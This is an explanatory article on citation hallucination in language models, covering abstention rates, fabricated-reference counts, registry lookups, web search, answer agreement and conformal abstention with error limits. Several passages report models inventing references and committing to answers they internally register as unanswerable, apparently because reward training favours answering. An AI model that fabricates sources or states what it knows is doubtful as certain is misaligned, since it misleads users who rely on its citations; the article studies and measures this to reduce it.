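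Two models with reasoning training, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, declined to answer 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They often invented information missing from the question, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally made this worse, even as it improved their accuracy on answerable problems. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Another language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are not reliable.

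The clearest link to the scoring argument comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. The models got worse at abstaining in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to decline. Such models seem to fail mainly because they lack an incentive to act on that signal.

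Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggests that the o1 models may have used the extra reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. *HALLUHARD* also found mixed effects from reasoning. AbstentionBench mostly tests flawed or unanswerable questions, whereas a request for a real paper's DOI has an answer. Its 24% figure describes two models from early 2025 and shouldn't be generalised to all reasoning models.

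### Newer models that cite more

Training can also increase the number of invented references by making a model cite more often. In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 90 research-level mathematics problems each, without internet access. One program picked out everything in the models' working that looked like a reference, and a second searched the web to check whether it existed. Of 19,864 mentions, 17.6% were fake, and 54% of the responses contained at least one fake.

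The eight models form four pairs, each with an older model and its newer counterpart:

| Older and newer model | Mentions per response | Fakes per response | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4-Pro | 4.9, 57.8 | 0.5, 11.6 | 10.2%, 20.1% |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9, 60.0 | 0.1, 8.3 | 5.3%, 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5, 36.7 | 1.4, 7.7 | 21.5%, 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3, 32.7 | 4.5, 4.8 | 22.2%, 14.7% |

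The number of fakes per response rose in every pair, though only slightly in the last. The share of mentions that were fake rose in two pairs, stayed level in one and fell in one. Across all four pairs, the newer models mentioned about 5.6 times as many references as the older ones and produced 5.0 times as many fakes, so the overall share fell a little. Reporting only the share of references that are fake would hide most of this change. The counts cover the models' full reasoning, so someone who reads only the final answer may see fewer fakes. Newer models may also write longer reasoning, which leaves more room for references.

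Son and colleagues suggest that training with search tools caused the change. Developers increasingly let a model search the web during training and reward it for supporting its claims with sources. The model may learn that a good answer cites papers, and keep citing them when it has no search tool to find any. This would explain why the same change appeared in models from three companies. But the newer models also differ in size, data and other training, and Son and colleagues present the idea as an untested hypothesis. Researchers could test it by taking two copies of one model, training only one with search, and counting the references each gives when neither can search.

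Declining to solve a math problem doesn't help the reader if the model still invents citations. When Son and colleagues read 100 responses from the models they used to generate training data, 21 listed related references and then simply declared the problem open. In a separate test on 500 problems, they told Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking to make a real attempt and to say which steps it couldn't complete. The share of responses that made no attempt fell from 22% to 0%, and the share with fabricated citations fell from 38% to 7%. On these problems, the instruction gave the model something to write other than a survey of papers it couldn't recall.

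### What excessive declining costs

A model that declines too often withholds correct answers it could have given. These losses are hard to notice because a withheld reference leaves no trace, whereas readers may eventually discover a false one. In the Qwen2.5 results from Wei and colleagues, R-Tuning reduced wrong answers by about 50 per 100 questions, but it also reduced right answers by 13, more than half of the model's previous total. TruthRL gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than R-Tuning, with fewer than 2 additional wrong ones. R-Tuning would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did at least five or six times as much harm as a right one did good.

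The harm depends on what the user does next. If a right answer is worth *b* and a wrong one costs *h*, answering pays when

p > h/(b + h)

Suppose a researcher looking for leads checks every reference. A real one saves 20 minutes of searching, and a fake one takes 2 minutes to rule out. The threshold for answering is therefore 2/22, or about 9%. A model that answered only when it was 95% sure would withhold many useful suggestions. For an author who pastes references straight into a manuscript, a fake might do 19 times as much harm as a real one does good, so 95% would be the right threshold.

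There is also a theoretical case for tolerating some errors. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

If a developer fixes one rate of declining in training, the author and the researcher get the same tradeoff, so a setting that each could adjust would serve them better. Software can also look up references. If it checks every identifier before the user sees it, a fabricated one wastes only a fraction of a second, so developers can let the model guess far more often.

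## Checks that do not rely on the model's own doubt

A program that looks up each reference in a registry doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can catch fabrications that no confidence threshold would stop. But registries have gaps, and a real paper may not support the claim it is cited for.

### Looking up a reference

A full lookup has four steps:

1. *Resolve the identifier.* The program sends the DOI, PubMed number or other identifier to its registry. If the registry has no such entry, the identifier is probably fabricated or mistyped.
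2. *Fetch the record.* The registry returns the title, authors, journal and year that it holds for that identifier.
3. *Compare.* The program checks those details against what the model wrote.
4. *Replace or reject.* If the details match, the program puts the registry's record in place of the model's text, which also removes small errors such as an invented coauthor. If they don't match, it searches for the title, and rejects the reference if it finds no such work.

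A program that stops after the first step, checking that an identifier exists, will accept a mismatched one. In the invented example about hospital porters, the DOI ending in 0471 resolves, but it leads to an article on pacemaker batteries. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025), a study of Islamic texts written by chatbots, includes a real case in which a chatbot quoted the verse "There is no compulsion in religion" and cited it as Qur'an 2:62 (chapter 2, verse 62). That verse exists, so a check on the number alone would have missed the error. The study's software fetched the text of the Qur'an and found that the quoted words come from 2:256.

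The comparison should cover several fields. In the BibTeX study, Rao and Callison-Burch found that when a model described the wrong paper, the author, journal and year were usually all wrong together. They conclude that checking those three fields is enough to catch this error. The comparison should also include the title, since a research group can publish two papers in the same journal in one year.

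Titles need some tolerance, however. About 14% of the titles in the BibTeX study matched the true title only partly, mostly because of small differences in formatting. One common measure of similarity is

J = (words that appear in both titles) / (words that appear in either title)

The correction system that Rao and Callison-Burch built ignores words such as "and" and "in", and continues if J is at least 0.3. This threshold is loose enough to pass the fabricated title in the earlier example, "Rotating shifts and arterial stiffness in hospital porters". It shares three of nine distinct words with the real title, "Night shifts and blood pressure in hospital porters", so J is 0.33. The system then has a language model compare the two titles, which should catch the difference. A program that relied on the threshold alone would replace the fabricated reference with a real paper on a different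 question, and the new reference would pass every later lookup.

Some citations lack the details a program needs to look them up. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) examined chatbots' answers to religious questions, which often cited Hadiths (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did) without a book, chapter or number. These incomplete citations were much more common than fabrication. A program can still search for the wording, but that is slower and less certain than looking up a number.

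A failed lookup doesn't prove that a paper is fake, either. Every paper in the BibTeX study was real, yet 11.1% of the lookups made by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found nothing. The failure rate was 2.8% for quantum computing papers, 14.7% for recent papers, and 18.2% for artificial intelligence papers, because many workshop papers and preprints in that field have no DOI. The models could try again with a different query, and only 2.1% of entries had no successful lookup. A journal that automatically rejected any reference after one failed search would therefore reject many real ones.

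### Replacing the model's text with the record

Rao and Callison-Burch also measured how much the fourth step improves a model's references. They wrote a small tool called clibib, which sends a query to the Zotero Translation Server, open-source software that gathers records from Crossref, PubMed and other databases. Given a DOI, the server returns exactly one record, without using a language model.

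They tried the tool in two arrangements. In the first, the model had both web search and clibib, and had to find the paper's DOI or web address, look it up and write the entry in one process. Google's interface didn't support this combination, so only GPT-5 and Claude were tested this way. In the second, the model first wrote an entry using web search alone. A separate program then fetched the record, and the model revised its entry field by field without any tools, using the record's values wherever the titles matched.

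| Model | Fields correct with search only | Search and lookup together | Lookup, then revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |
| All three | 83.6% | not tested | 91.5% |

With the separate revision step, the share of entries that were correct in every field rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and DOI accuracy rose by 14.9 percentage points to about 90%. The revision introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and looked up records in one process.

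The combined process corrected 49.2% of missing fields, but only 18.1% of fabricated fields and 14.9% of fields that belonged to another paper or version. If a model starts with the wrong paper, it looks up that paper, and the database returns an accurate record of it. The separate revision step corrected a larger share of fabricated fields than the combined process did, by 22 percentage points for GPT-5 and 32 for Claude.

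In that second arrangement, the program took the web address or DOI from the benchmark's data about each paper, not from the model's entry. Most users checking a chatbot's reference have only what the chatbot wrote, which may include a false DOI. Rao and Callison-Burch credit the gain to separating search from revision, but some of it probably came from starting with the right identifier. The results for the combined process are closer to what a user could expect.

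The researchers built much of their answer key from the same server that clibib uses, which could have made the tool look more accurate than it is. In the three subjects where they had also checked the key against other databases, accuracy rose by 9.8 points, compared with 8.0 overall. This is some reassurance, although those databases covered only some of the papers.

It may be better still to keep the model from writing the entry at all. Rao and Callison-Burch cite an experiment by Szeider in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions. When software exported the entries directly from DBLP, a computer science index, 82.7% were perfect, compared with 28.2% with web search alone. The model still had to find the right paper, but it could no longer miscopy the details.

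### What web search leaves uncorrected

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which should help them cite papers that exist. Fan and colleagues ran two models on *HALLUHARD* with and without search, and for the research questions they reported bad references separately from claims that the cited source didn't support:

| Model | Bad references, no search | Bad references, search | Unsupported claims, no search | Unsupported claims, search |
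|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad references for both models. It removed about two-thirds of Claude's unsupported claims but less than a third of GPT-5.2's.

These figures also show that once a model can search, a registry lookup would miss most of its citation errors. With search on, 29.6% of Claude's claims failed at least one of the two checks. A perfect lookup would catch the 7.0% with bad references, but the other 22.6% cited a sound reference that did not support the claim. For GPT-5.2, 46.2% of all claims cited a sound reference that did not support them.

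One cause is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model may therefore have described a paper's findings after seeing only the title and a short extract. Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often found research papers. Claude's lower rate may be partly because it chose sources that are easier to read.

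Search helped about as much on medical guidelines but made no clear difference in two other cases. Claude's hallucination rate on programming questions went from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions went from 33.5% to 35.6%. Both increases could be due to chance. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the exact percentages may not apply to their current products.

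Checking whether a source supports a claim takes far longer than resolving a DOI. The two postgraduate students who checked *HALLUHARD*'s automated judge needed around ten hours for just over 120 claims, because they had to understand each paper first. The judge is much faster but sometimes disagreed with the students, so a careful author should use such a judge only to decide which sources to read first.

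### Agreement between answers

When no registry can settle a question, software can compare several answers to it, either from one model asked repeatedly or from different models. A reference that a model has properly learned should come out much the same each time, while a guess is likely to vary. If two models each guess the last four digits of a DOI at random, they will agree on average once in 10,000 tries. Naser found that 95.6% of references named by three or more models were real.

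Checking whether several models agree catches errors only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each get 20% of questions wrong, and the software accepts an answer only if all three agree. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.8% of questions, and even then they will rarely give the same wrong answer. But if all three have learned the same popular mistakes for 5% of questions, the software will accept all of those errors, and adding a fourth model trained on the same text won't help.

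Churilov found that different models often invent the same package names, so agreement between models is better evidence for a DOI than for a package name. Several models could also repeat the same false attribution if it appears on many websites.

Repeated answers from one model are weaker evidence than answers from several models, because the same gaps and false associations affect every attempt. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) points out that a model can state a falsehood consistently and with apparent certainty. The paper adds that a sign of unreliability doesn't show that the model knows the right answer, so disagreement between answers can justify declining but can't supply a correction.

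Asking again in the same conversation is the weakest version of this check. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. The model's input for each reply includes the whole conversation, with its earlier mistakes, so it may be copying them. A better way to get a second opinion is to start a new conversation, preferably with another company's model.

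Software can also use a second model to check the first one's citation, but the second model may approve false citations too often. *Visual Sanad* (2026) tested whether models that can read images could spot false Qur'anic citations in them. Strong models could, but many open-weight models were poor at telling true citations from false ones and were heavily biased towards calling them valid. If three such models all approve a citation, that is weak evidence that it is valid, because they would probably have approved a false one too.

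### Declining with a limit on the error rate

A system that compares answers still needs a rule for how much disagreement to tolerate. Conformal abstention sets that rule using answers already known to be right or wrong, with the aim of keeping errors below a chosen limit. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer collects a calibration set, a sample of requests with known answers that resemble the requests the system will receive.
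2. The system answers them all and gives each answer a doubt score, such as the share of models that disagreed with the majority.
3. For each possible threshold, the developer takes the answers with doubt scores below it and counts the errors among them.
4. Because a small sample may contain few errors by luck, the developer calculates an upper limit on the true answered-only rate.
5. The developer chooses the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the upper limit below the target. From then on, the system declines whenever an answer's doubt score is above that threshold.

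Methods in this family differ in how they allow for luck. One option is the Clopper-Pearson limit, which is the highest error rate that could still plausibly have produced so few errors. If *k* of the *n* accepted answers are wrong, the limit *u* is the solution of

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true error rate were *u*, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of *n*. The developer picks δ, the tolerated risk that the true rate is above the limit. With δ at 5%, the limit is 10.2% for five errors among 100 accepted answers and 3.0% for no errors.

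Certifying a strict limit on the error rate takes a lot of data. For a limit of 1%, the developer needs at least 299 accepted answers with no errors.

Trying many thresholds raises the risk of choosing one that did well by luck. A union bound corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, 100 accepted answers without an error would support an error-rate limit of 5.8% instead of 3.0%.

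Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, applied this kind of limit to quotations from the Qur'an and Hadith. Their data came from a public competition that *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes as the first shared task on capturing hallucinations in Islamic content. Competitors had to label every passage they were given. Rushdi and colleagues added the option to decline, without retraining any model. They combined seven sets of model outputs, some already public and some from their own runs, and declined whenever too many of the seven disagreed with the majority. They chose the threshold for disagreement on a calibration portion of the data, using a Clopper-Pearson limit with the union-bound correction.

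When the system declined 44% of the items, 94% of its remaining labels were right. For every 100 items, it therefore gave about 53 right labels and 3 wrong ones. Wrong labels made up 6% of its answers (the answered-only rate) and about 3.4% of all its responses (the all-response rate). Most of the seven outputs agreed on these wrong labels, as one would expect if the models share some errors. The published summary doesn't give the rejection precision, so the system may have declined many items that it would have labelled correctly.

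The system needed to decline only 14% of items to exceed the leaderboard's reference score. The comparison is loose because the competition's systems labelled every item and were scored on different items. Rushdi and colleagues used the development set because the test set's answers aren't public, and they treat the leaderboard only as a reference line.

A limit of this kind applies to the system's answers as a group and does not limit the chance of error in any particular one. The system could be wrong on 1% of well-known verses and 15% of obscure Hadiths and still have an overall error rate of 6%. A document with more quotations is also more likely to contain an error, as is a longer list of references. If each quotation had an independent 6% chance of being wrong, about 46% of sermons with ten quotations would contain at least one error.

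The limit also depends on new requests resembling the calibration set. A threshold set on famous verses may fail on rare Hadiths, much as the component that Terven and colleagues calibrated on TriviaQA let through far too many errors on NQ-Open. Even when the requests match, the calibration sample may be misleading, with probability up to δ. The method also doesn't guarantee a useful number of answers. If the models agree on their mistakes as often as on their right answers, the system can meet a strict limit only by declining nearly every request.

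Direct comparison avoids these uncertainties where a complete and authoritative text exists. The Qur'an has a fixed text with numbered verses, so software can check a quotation against it word by word. Hadiths are harder to check because the same report may appear in several collections with different wording and numbering. A system that can't find a clear match still needs a rule for when to decline.
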